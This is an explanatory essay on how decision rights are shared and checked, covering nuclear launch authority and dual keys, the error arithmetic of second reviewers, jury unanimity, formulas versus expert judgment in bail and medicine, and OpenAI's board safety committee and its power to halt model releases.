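Voting by crews helps both to prevent unauthorised launches and to ensure that genuine orders are carried out. Leaving the codes aside, if each of a squadron's five crews had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to launch without orders, and any crew could launch alone, the risk for the squadron would be about 1 in 200. Requiring two crews reduces it to about 1 in 100,000, provided they act independently. If each crew had a one-in-five chance of failing to act on a genuine order, the missiles would still fire 99 per cent of the time with two crews required, compared with 33 per cent if all five had to vote.

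All these checks establish only whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. The President alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), military advisers can advise the President but must then transmit and carry out the order. Officers in an underground bunker don't know why an order was given, and if three of the five crews refuse, the missiles still fire.

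The President's sole authority to use nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the Army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb without President Truman's express authority. In 1948 Truman said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one, and his National Security Council made presidential control formal policy that year. Neither the 1945 instruction nor the 1948 policy required the President to get anyone else's consent.

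Officials have occasionally tried to add an informal second check on a President's launch order. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check with him or the Secretary of State if Nixon ordered a launch. At the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley asked officers to call him if Trump ordered one. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would not have had to follow either instruction. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and in peacetime the senior ones would have time to ask questions. But during a war, a President can much more easily argue that a strike is legal.

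### A key for each ally

Allies have also sought a veto over each other's weapons. In 1943 President Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. A 1946 American law ended that arrangement. When American bombers and bomb parts began arriving at British bases in 1950, Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked Truman for a written promise to consult Britain. Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed.

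Later agreements went further, but with qualifications. In 1952 the United States and Britain called the use of the British bases a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". In 1962 they promised to consult their NATO allies before using nuclear weapons "if time permits". These conditions mean that an ally may lose its say in an emergency, when it would most want one.

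A physical dual key gives stronger protection. From 1959 to 1963, British crews operated American Thor missiles in England. A launch required a British officer's key and an American officer's key, which armed the warhead, so neither country could carry out a nuclear strike with the missiles alone. But the United States had other weapons elsewhere, so Britain could block an attack from those launch sites but couldn't prevent a nuclear war.

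### What a second reviewer does to errors

Suppose two reviewers each approve 20 per cent of unsafe proposals and block 20 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, the share of unsafe proposals that get through falls to 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But only 64 per cent of safe proposals are then approved (0.8 × 0.8), so wrong refusals rise from 20 per cent to 36 per cent.

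| Who must approve | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two | 4% | 36% |
| Either of two | 36% | 4% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed how an organisation's structure affects the way individual errors combine. It compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at each level, as in the second row, with a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve it, as when a founder tries one bank after another. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

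The better structure depends on how common unsafe proposals are and how much more harm a wrong approval does than a wrong refusal. In the example, the second key prevents 16 wrong approvals for every 100 unsafe proposals and causes 16 wrong refusals for every 100 safe ones. If only one proposal in 100 is unsafe, the second key is worth having when a wrong approval does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A mistaken nuclear launch would easily meet that test, but most faulty software updates would not.

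A committee can reduce both errors, as the last two rows show, but it needs more reviewers. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed the gain from extra evaluation against its cost to find how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. Engineers can in theory build a perfectly reliable system from unreliable parts, but Sah (1991) points out that it would need infinitely many parts and so cost an infinite amount.

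These figures change a great deal if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If they always make the same mistakes, both error rates stay at 20 per cent despite the second key. With a correlation of 0.5, wrong approvals fall by only 8 percentage points, to 12 per cent, and wrong refusals rise by the same amount, to 28 per cent.

The worst combination is two reviewers who overlook the same dangers but object to different harmless details. Wrong approvals stay at 20 per cent while wrong refusals rise to 36 per cent. This could happen if both reviewers depend on a company's incomplete documents, as the foreign authorities that accepted the 737 MAX did.

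### The second officer on submarine B-59

People often tell one episode of the Cuban missile crisis as a story about a vote. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation in Washington, the captains had verbal instructions to fire the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

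On the night of 27 October, one of these submarines, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired past it. The National Security Archive (2022) concludes from Soviet officers' later accounts that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signals officer was blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

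Most of these accounts come from men who did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did witness it, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he avoided discussing nuclear use and his own part in preventing it. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the popular version, in which two officers' approval would normally have been enough to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. The Archive's account includes no such vote.

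The episode is therefore poor evidence for a formal rule requiring several officers to agree. It better supports the point about independent errors, because Arkhipov had seen something the captain had missed and so could correct him.

### Key-holders who rely on each other

A second key-holder may also make the first less careful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. One fault can defeat several safeguards at once, for example if a new guard is secretly working for thieves. Guards may also leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

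In the example, two reviewers who relax because they have each other would approve more unsafe proposals than one careful reviewer only if their individual error rates rose from 20 to almost 45 per cent. If they also share blind spots, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a rise to about 31 per cent is enough.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a safeguard could backfire under given assumptions, but not how often real guards behave that way. Sagan accepted that extra guards might still be worth having. His argument is strongest against a second key-holder who signs whatever the first has signed, because the first may then be relying on a check that nobody performs.

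### Why a unanimous vote can mislead

Even careful people may vote against their own evidence when a decision has to be unanimous. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied this in juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. If conviction requires all twelve jurors, one juror's vote affects the verdict only when the other eleven vote to convict. A juror who has doubts may reason that eleven people who saw signs of guilt are probably right, and vote with them. If every juror reasons this way, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it appears. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity can then lead juries to convict many innocent people and acquit many guilty ones, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

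The same reasoning applies to safety reviewers who must all approve a proposal. Suppose that half the proposals are unsafe, that the reviewers can't talk to each other, and that they consider approving an unsafe proposal as bad as refusing a safe one. If three reviewers each follow their own evidence, 0.8 per cent of unsafe proposals get through. If they vote strategically, about 8 per cent do, and with twelve strategic reviewers the figure rises to about 14 per cent. The twelve would also refuse about 37 per cent of safe proposals, so they would make both mistakes more often than a panel of three in which any two can approve a proposal.

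The problem does not arise in this example with only two reviewers. If one sees signs of danger and the other approves, their evidence is evenly balanced, so neither gains by ignoring their own. Three reviewers will also vote honestly if they are cautious enough to want to be 90 per cent sure of safety, because two favourable opinions and one unfavourable one make them only 80 per cent sure. The objection is therefore more serious for a large panel than for two key-holders.

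People seem to vote strategically. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made decisions like a jury's. When the verdict had to be unanimous, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained these individual votes well but the groups' decisions less accurately.

Real jurors also discuss the case before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* supports unanimity using models that allow for discussion and for mistrials when jurors can't agree. Discussion lets a reviewer share a doubt instead of guessing what the others know. It can also make reviewers' mistakes less independent, because a confident colleague may persuade the doubter to agree. Reviewers could write down their conclusions before they meet so that there is a record of the doubt.

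### What happens if they can't agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that a policy becomes harder to change as its veto players, the people and bodies who must agree to the change, become more numerous or want more different things. Suppose two people must agree on how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. One wants 3 and the other wants 6. If the rule is already between 3 and 6, any change will make one of them unhappier, so the rule stays where it is. Adding a third person who wants 5 makes no difference, but adding one who wants 9 means that any rule between 3 and 9 will stay in place.

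Extra vetoes make it more likely that people will fail to agree, so they improve safety only if the result of disagreement is safe. If a second person had to approve the President's launch order, disagreement in peacetime would be safe because no missiles would be launched. During a nuclear attack, the same requirement could leave the United States unable to respond.

Much of the resistance to a second key comes from this fear. Experts estimate that a President would have less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Knight-Boyle notes that the other key-holder might be dead or unreachable, or might disagree. The usual candidate, the Secretary of Defense, is the President's appointee and so might not be much of a check. When a group at the think tank CSIS discussed giving a key to cabinet members or congressional leaders, some worried that the delay and uncertainty would weaken deterrence,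 which depends on enemies expecting retaliation.

Delay is a much weaker objection when the President wants to strike first and no missiles are on the way. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed requiring the Secretary of Defense to certify that such an order is valid and the Attorney General to certify that it is legal, except during an enemy attack, though someone would still have to decide whether an attack had begun. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks limits on a first strike may be possible, though current bills have little support. Knight-Boyle is more doubtful and suggests sole authority may be the best option as long as nuclear weapons exist.

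American standing orders once had a much more dangerous default. Between 1957 and 1968, they called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, all the advisers at a meeting with President Johnson recommended significant changes to reduce the risk, and he revised the orders.

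The default also matters when stopping a system that is already running. If the two reviewers in the example must agree to shut it down, they will stop a dangerous system only 64 per cent of the time. If either can shut it down alone, they will stop a dangerous system 96 per cent of the time, but will also interrupt a safe one 36 per cent of the time. An AI company that requires its chief executive and its risk officer to agree before releasing a model could therefore let either of them withdraw it later. Needless withdrawals would do little harm if the two could quickly agree to restore the model, but much more harm if hospitals had come to depend on it.

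## Bail and medical diagnosis: expert judgment against formulas

A second key-holder adds little if neither key-holder can judge the question well. For decisions that come up thousands of times, a principal may be able to use a formula instead of anyone's judgment. The formula might, for example, add up points for a defendant's earlier arrests and recommend jail above a certain score. This is a fixed rule built from past results. If it predicts better than the expert, giving the expert discretion will usually make the decisions worse.

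### Clinicians and equations

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people from facts about them. A clinician thinks about the facts and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. A mechanical method, such as an equation or a table, always gives the same prediction for the same facts. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that tested both against outcomes that later became known, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. In nearly all of them, the mechanical method was right at least as often as the clinicians.

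In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, William Grove and Paul Meehl later drew on 136 studies and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove and other colleagues, combined the results of many studies and found the mechanical method about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the counting method, it was clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. Experienced clinicians did no better against it than beginners. Clinicians did worse relative to the mechanical method when they had information from an interview, which many of them would have expected to help.

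The formulas' advantage is modest, and many studies found none. But a formula that only matches an expert is still cheaper, and outsiders can check how it produced its answer. A more serious limitation is that researchers can compare the two only where someone has recorded many past cases and their outcomes. The 136 studies therefore provide little evidence about questions that have never come up before.

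Clinicians often reply that they use both judgment and formulas. Grove and Meehl answer that this is impossible when the two disagree, because someone then has to choose between them. Meehl had earlier described a case in which judgment should override the formula. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema this evening, but the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

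Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 cases out of 100. An expert who overrules it in only two cases, and is right nine times out of ten, raises the score to 81.6 on average. An expert who sees exceptions too readily and overrules it in ten cases, picked no better than at random, turns eight right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones, which lowers the score to 74. Overruling helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks, though it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

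### Bail, and the defendants nobody released

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. This depends largely on whether the defendant seems likely to miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases from New York City and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions.

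The comparison is difficult because nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the algorithm would have released someone whom a judge jailed, there is no outcome to check. The researchers could assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with a similar record. But the judge may have jailed this person for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in court.

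Kleinberg and colleagues got around this partly by using differences between judges. Some judges release many more people than others, although chance largely decides which judge hears which case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and 18 of them misbehave. A stricter judge with a similar 100 defendants releases 80, and 15 misbehave. The researchers let the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail instead. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can count how many of the remaining 80 misbehaved. If six of the ten jailed were among the 18 who misbehaved, that leaves 12 cases of misconduct, three fewer than the stricter judge had with the same number of people released.

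The algorithm also did better than the judges in the real data. Using one simulation, the researchers estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and the researchers found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. These figures need more caution than the comparison between judges because they come from reordering all the defendants, including those the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how some of them would have behaved if released.

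### The few judges who overrule well

Courts that use such an algorithm usually let the judge overrule it, in the hope that the judge will notice exceptional facts that the algorithm misses. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges received reports that gave separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, a recommendation, and facts that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness. The judges overruled 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

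A judge may overrule an algorithm simply because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have misbehaved. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match it on this test, however strict they are.

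Here too, outcomes were missing for the people judges had detained. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of a low-scoring group and 12 per cent of those released misbehave, while another releases 90 per cent and 14 per cent misbehave. Extending a line through these two points gives an estimate that 16 per cent would misbehave if a judge released the whole group. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines across many judges and at many scores.

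Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent could have had less misconduct by tossing a coin. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm alone, an increase of 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers reported the same split in the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

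These figures depend on the random assignment of cases and on extending the lines sensibly. If one assumes instead that all jailed defendants would have behaved well, or that all would have misbehaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. The results held up when the researchers drew the lines in other ways, and when they measured only violent crime or only missed court dates.

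Good and bad judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded risk factors. They differed in how they used other facts about the defendants. In a survey about when they set money bail, the good judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, while the bad judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The bad judges also put too much weight on weak predictors, such as an address in another state.

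It would be hard to let only the good judges overrule the algorithm, because most judges heard too few cases for the researchers to say reliably how good each one was. The good judges also resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A principal could therefore know that about one expert in ten deserves discretion but be unable to identify those experts.

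These judges usually decided from the written report, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes. Longer hearings might help them notice more, but the studies that Grove and colleagues collected give little reason to expect interviews to help much.

### Exceptions and excuses

Hiring managers have a similar problem. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but a manager could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. If managers made these exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers than other managers with similar applicants.

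Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. Length of stay is only one sign of a good hire, but it matters a lot to firms that must keep training replacements. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

People can also follow or ignore a formula for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes how judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when the system began to give them recommendations, although its predictions of risk stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright estimates that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. She thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point to the official advice if someone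 released on that advice commits a crime.

Elections can have the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before a competitive election. This effect faded soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. Public pressure made these judges follow the algorithm more often only when it recommended detention, the choice voters were less likely to punish. A delegate meant to correct a formula therefore needs some protection from blame as well as skill.

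### Pollution inspectors who knew where to look

Discretion looks much better in a study from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers had also tested centrally paid pollution auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for some of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. This prevented favouritism in the extra inspections, but the plants complied only slightly more than before.

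When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it thought were dirtiest. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst might get ten. The regulator reserved its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, so little happened when an inspector found an ordinary plant slightly over the limit. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the experiment's treatment group as in the comparison group, because random visits reached fewer of the worst offenders.

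Using a model of how plants and the regulator behave, Duflo and colleagues then estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less direct evidence than the finding that the extra random inspections achieved little. The regulator was also compared with a much weaker alternative than the bail judges were, because random selection ignores everything known about a plant. A formula could select the plants with the worst past readings and might have matched the regulator, especially since the study found that the regulator's own information about pollution was poor.

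Still, the regulator easily beat chance, which most of the bail judges failed to do when they overruled their algorithm. The regulator's discretion was better than a rule that treated all plants alike, even though it gave officials more room to favour a particular factory.

### When an expert has had the chance to learn

Some of this difference comes from what the experts could learn on the job. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without being able to explain them. They had expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for past cases to be a guide to new ones, and the expert must have had a real chance to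 learn its patterns through long practice and quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that expertise appears only under particular conditions.

Bail cases are regular enough for an algorithm to find useful patterns, but judges get poor feedback for learning them. A judge who jails a harmless person never finds out that the person was harmless. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may hear about it only months later and may draw the wrong lesson, because one case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

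Pollution inspectors have a better chance to learn, because each visit produces a reading that they can compare with their guess about the plant and remember the next year. But they learn nothing about plants they never visit, much as judges learn nothing from people they jail. A regulator could use a small share of random inspections to discover what it overlooks when it chooses which plants to visit, even if random inspections are a poor way to punish polluters.

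An experiment with volunteers also suggests that feedback matters. Earlier research had found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as well as a statistical algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the test under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. However, algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially large when people were not told straight away whether each answer was right. Algorithms were also more accurate when both had more facts about each defendant.

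*Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This popular criticism of bail algorithms is a good reason to doubt an expensive product whose workings nobody outside the company can examine, but a weaker reason to prefer judges, who seldom get the immediate feedback that helped the online workers.

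A formula also depends on regular patterns, but it can be based on outcomes that take years to appear, as long as somebody records them. Experts are most useful where feedback is quick and much of the useful information never reaches a database. A typical case is a nurse who notices that a newborn looks slightly unwell.

### Doctors with an algorithm beside them

Medicine contains both kinds of task, so its record is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with an irregular heartbeat, which found that most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification and that many doctors chose no better than at random. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines about medicines less often than other people. These families may know when a guideline doesn't apply to them, or they may be more willing to ignore advice.

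A good algorithm does not always improve a good doctor's decisions. Angelova and colleagues describe an experiment in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more likely to decide correctly, on average, only when they also had background information about the patient. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where the people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are worse than the algorithm are also bad at judging when to trust it.

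A large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening had more encouraging results in 2025. Normally two radiologists read every scan. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues used an algorithm to decide whether each scan needed one reader or two, and to mark suspicious areas. Among more than 100,000 women, this method found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. The radiologists still made the decisions, and the trial did not test the algorithm without them. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

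Working with an algorithm may weaken the skills of the person who is supposed to check it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied Polish doctors who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the AI. The 2025 study compared two periods and did not assign the AI at random, so something else may have caused the decline. If the AI did cause it, a hospital that relies on a doctor to catch the algorithm's mistakes also has to give that doctor regular practice without it.

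The best arrangement may also differ from one expert to another. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a 2025 field experiment in which Krakowski and colleagues tested whether AI help for sales staff at a pharmaceutical company should be adapted to how each person thinks. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single policy on human oversight will suit both the best judges and the worst.

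### Harms that have never happened

Neither a formula nor an expert can learn from disasters that have not happened. Suppose a regulator has approved 30 products of a new kind, and none has caused a catastrophe. If each product had the same chance of causing one, that chance could still have been as high as 9.5 per cent, because 30 safe products in a row would then occur about one time in 20. To rule out a chance above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the regulator would need about 3,000 safe approvals. The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful for successive AI models that differ mainly in being more capable.

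The formula's success in psychology and bail doesn't carry over to such a case, because an equation fitted to a record without disasters has no data for estimating their probability. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* makes the more general point that algorithms do not necessarily outperform people in deeply uncertain settings. The expert's past success is also a poor guide here. Someone who has correctly judged a hundred ordinary faults has had no practice with an unprecedented one, but may feel just as sure about it.

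Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg suggests one way to judge a warning from an expert who has no track record. Nobody needs statistics to predict that someone with a broken leg will skip the cinema, because everyone understands why the injury keeps a person at home. Thiokol's engineers had little data, but they could explain why cold seals might fail, and others could test that explanation. A warning with an explanation of how the harm would happen deserves more weight than one based only on a feeling, though an expert can also convincingly explain a danger that doesn't exist.

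Safety reviewers cannot practise on catastrophes, but they may be able to build a record on parts of the problem. They can predict whether a known attack will get past a safeguard, or how the next capability test will turn out, and find out within days whether they were right. A principal could score those predictions to identify reviewers who are often wrong about smaller things. Experts also tend to be better at collecting information than at combining it, so the principal could ask them to rate each part separately and combine the ratings with a rule fixed in advance, which would make their judgments more consistent. Neither step would show that anyone can predict the catastrophe itself.

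A city that wants to be more careful about bail can lower the score at which the algorithm recommends jail, instead of finding more careful judges. It can then use the data to estimate roughly how much crime this prevents and how many more people it jails. A principal without a reliable score can't do this. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the principal should stop whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.1 per cent. But one expert may put that chance at 0.05 per cent and another at 0.5 per cent, with no record that can settle which is right. The decision then depends largely on which expert the principal chooses, so the principal has to choose openly for caution or for boldness, without claiming that either expert has proved the better forecaster.

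## OpenAI: a board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI has a committee of directors that can stop it from releasing a model. Management would otherwise make that decision, so management is the principal and the committee is its delegate. Legally, though, the committee gets its power from the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI set this up in several steps, after its directors tried and failed to use a much larger power.

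### The dismissal that failed

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory and later raised money through a company it controlled. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, which it could legally do without anyone else's consent. But almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, writes that the divisions behind the dismissal made more people worry that OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

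The board had formal authority over who ran the company, but the people the company couldn't do without had the real authority. Without its staff, OpenAI would have been of little use to the nonprofit's mission. Hart and Moore's chef on a yacht had similar power, because the owner could dismiss the chef but would then lose the cooking.

Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, the episode suggests that a very large power can be harder to use than a small one. Delaying one model costs money and annoys people, but it doesn't force every employee to choose between the board and the chief executive.

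### From advice to a power of delay

A month after the crisis, OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling catastrophic risks. The framework set up a Safety Advisory Group inside the company, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies.

In May 2024 OpenAI announced a board-level safety and security committee that could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four directors, and five senior staff also had seats, including the heads of security and preparedness. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on whether his own company was careful enough.

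Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would now oversee launches along with the full board, and could delay a release until the company dealt with the committee's concerns.

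These changes removed the member with the strongest reason to approve a release and gave the others more than an advisory role. They did less to address how the committee gets information. Company leaders were to brief it on the safety tests of major models, and representatives of the safety teams were to meet with it regularly.

### What two attorneys general secured

OpenAI then wanted a new structure to make raising money easier. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, describes the original plan as an ordinary public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders) alongside a separate philanthropic nonprofit. The nonprofit would have had no explicit role in AI safety.

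The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could object. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

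Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.

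The committee can halt a release that the thresholds permit, so it exercises delegated judgment rather than just applying a rule, and it can act on a danger that nobody thought to write down. The memorandum also sets no limit on how long a halt may last, so unlike in the drug-approval example, nothing caps the committee's caution.

The ban on considering profits still leaves directors room to argue for a release. A director may not say that a delay would upset investors, but could argue that the public would lose a useful product or that a less careful rival would take the lead. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. Two directors who ignored money could therefore still disagree about a release, so the choice of directors matters as much as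 the instruction.

The memorandum also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. This might matter more than the power to halt, because if a release needs approval, a busy or divided committee blocks it by not acting. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need approval.

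OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and it must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would settle disputes about the memorandum. But the memorandum doesn't give the committee's members fixed terms or protect them from removal. A nonprofit board that wanted a more lenient committee could try to replace its members without changing its powers.

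Opinions differed on how much the terms achieved. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought they gave the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Kolter told O'Brien that the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

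### Who decides before the committee does

By the time a model reaches the committee, several other people have formed a view of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the main steps.

| Layer | Part in the decision | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Staff evaluators | Test the model and its safeguards | The company |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends which safeguards the model needs | The company |
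| Management | Approves or rejects the recommendation | The company |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees these decisions and can halt a release | The nonprofit |
| Nonprofit board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | The nonprofit |

Everyone in the first three layers works for the company that wants to release the model. Warnings about the shuttle's seals were supposed to reach the top of NASA by a similar route. If each layer passes on 80 per cent of the serious doubts it hears, the committee will learn of only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the committee also talks to the testers directly, and independently picks up half of all serious doubts that way, its share rises to about 76 per cent. Kolter's right to attend company board meetings helps less, because a doubt that stops at management won't reach those meetings either.

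It is also unclear which decisions go through all the layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording could mean that small decisions don't need a board committee, which would be sensible, but it could also leave management to judge which decisions are small.

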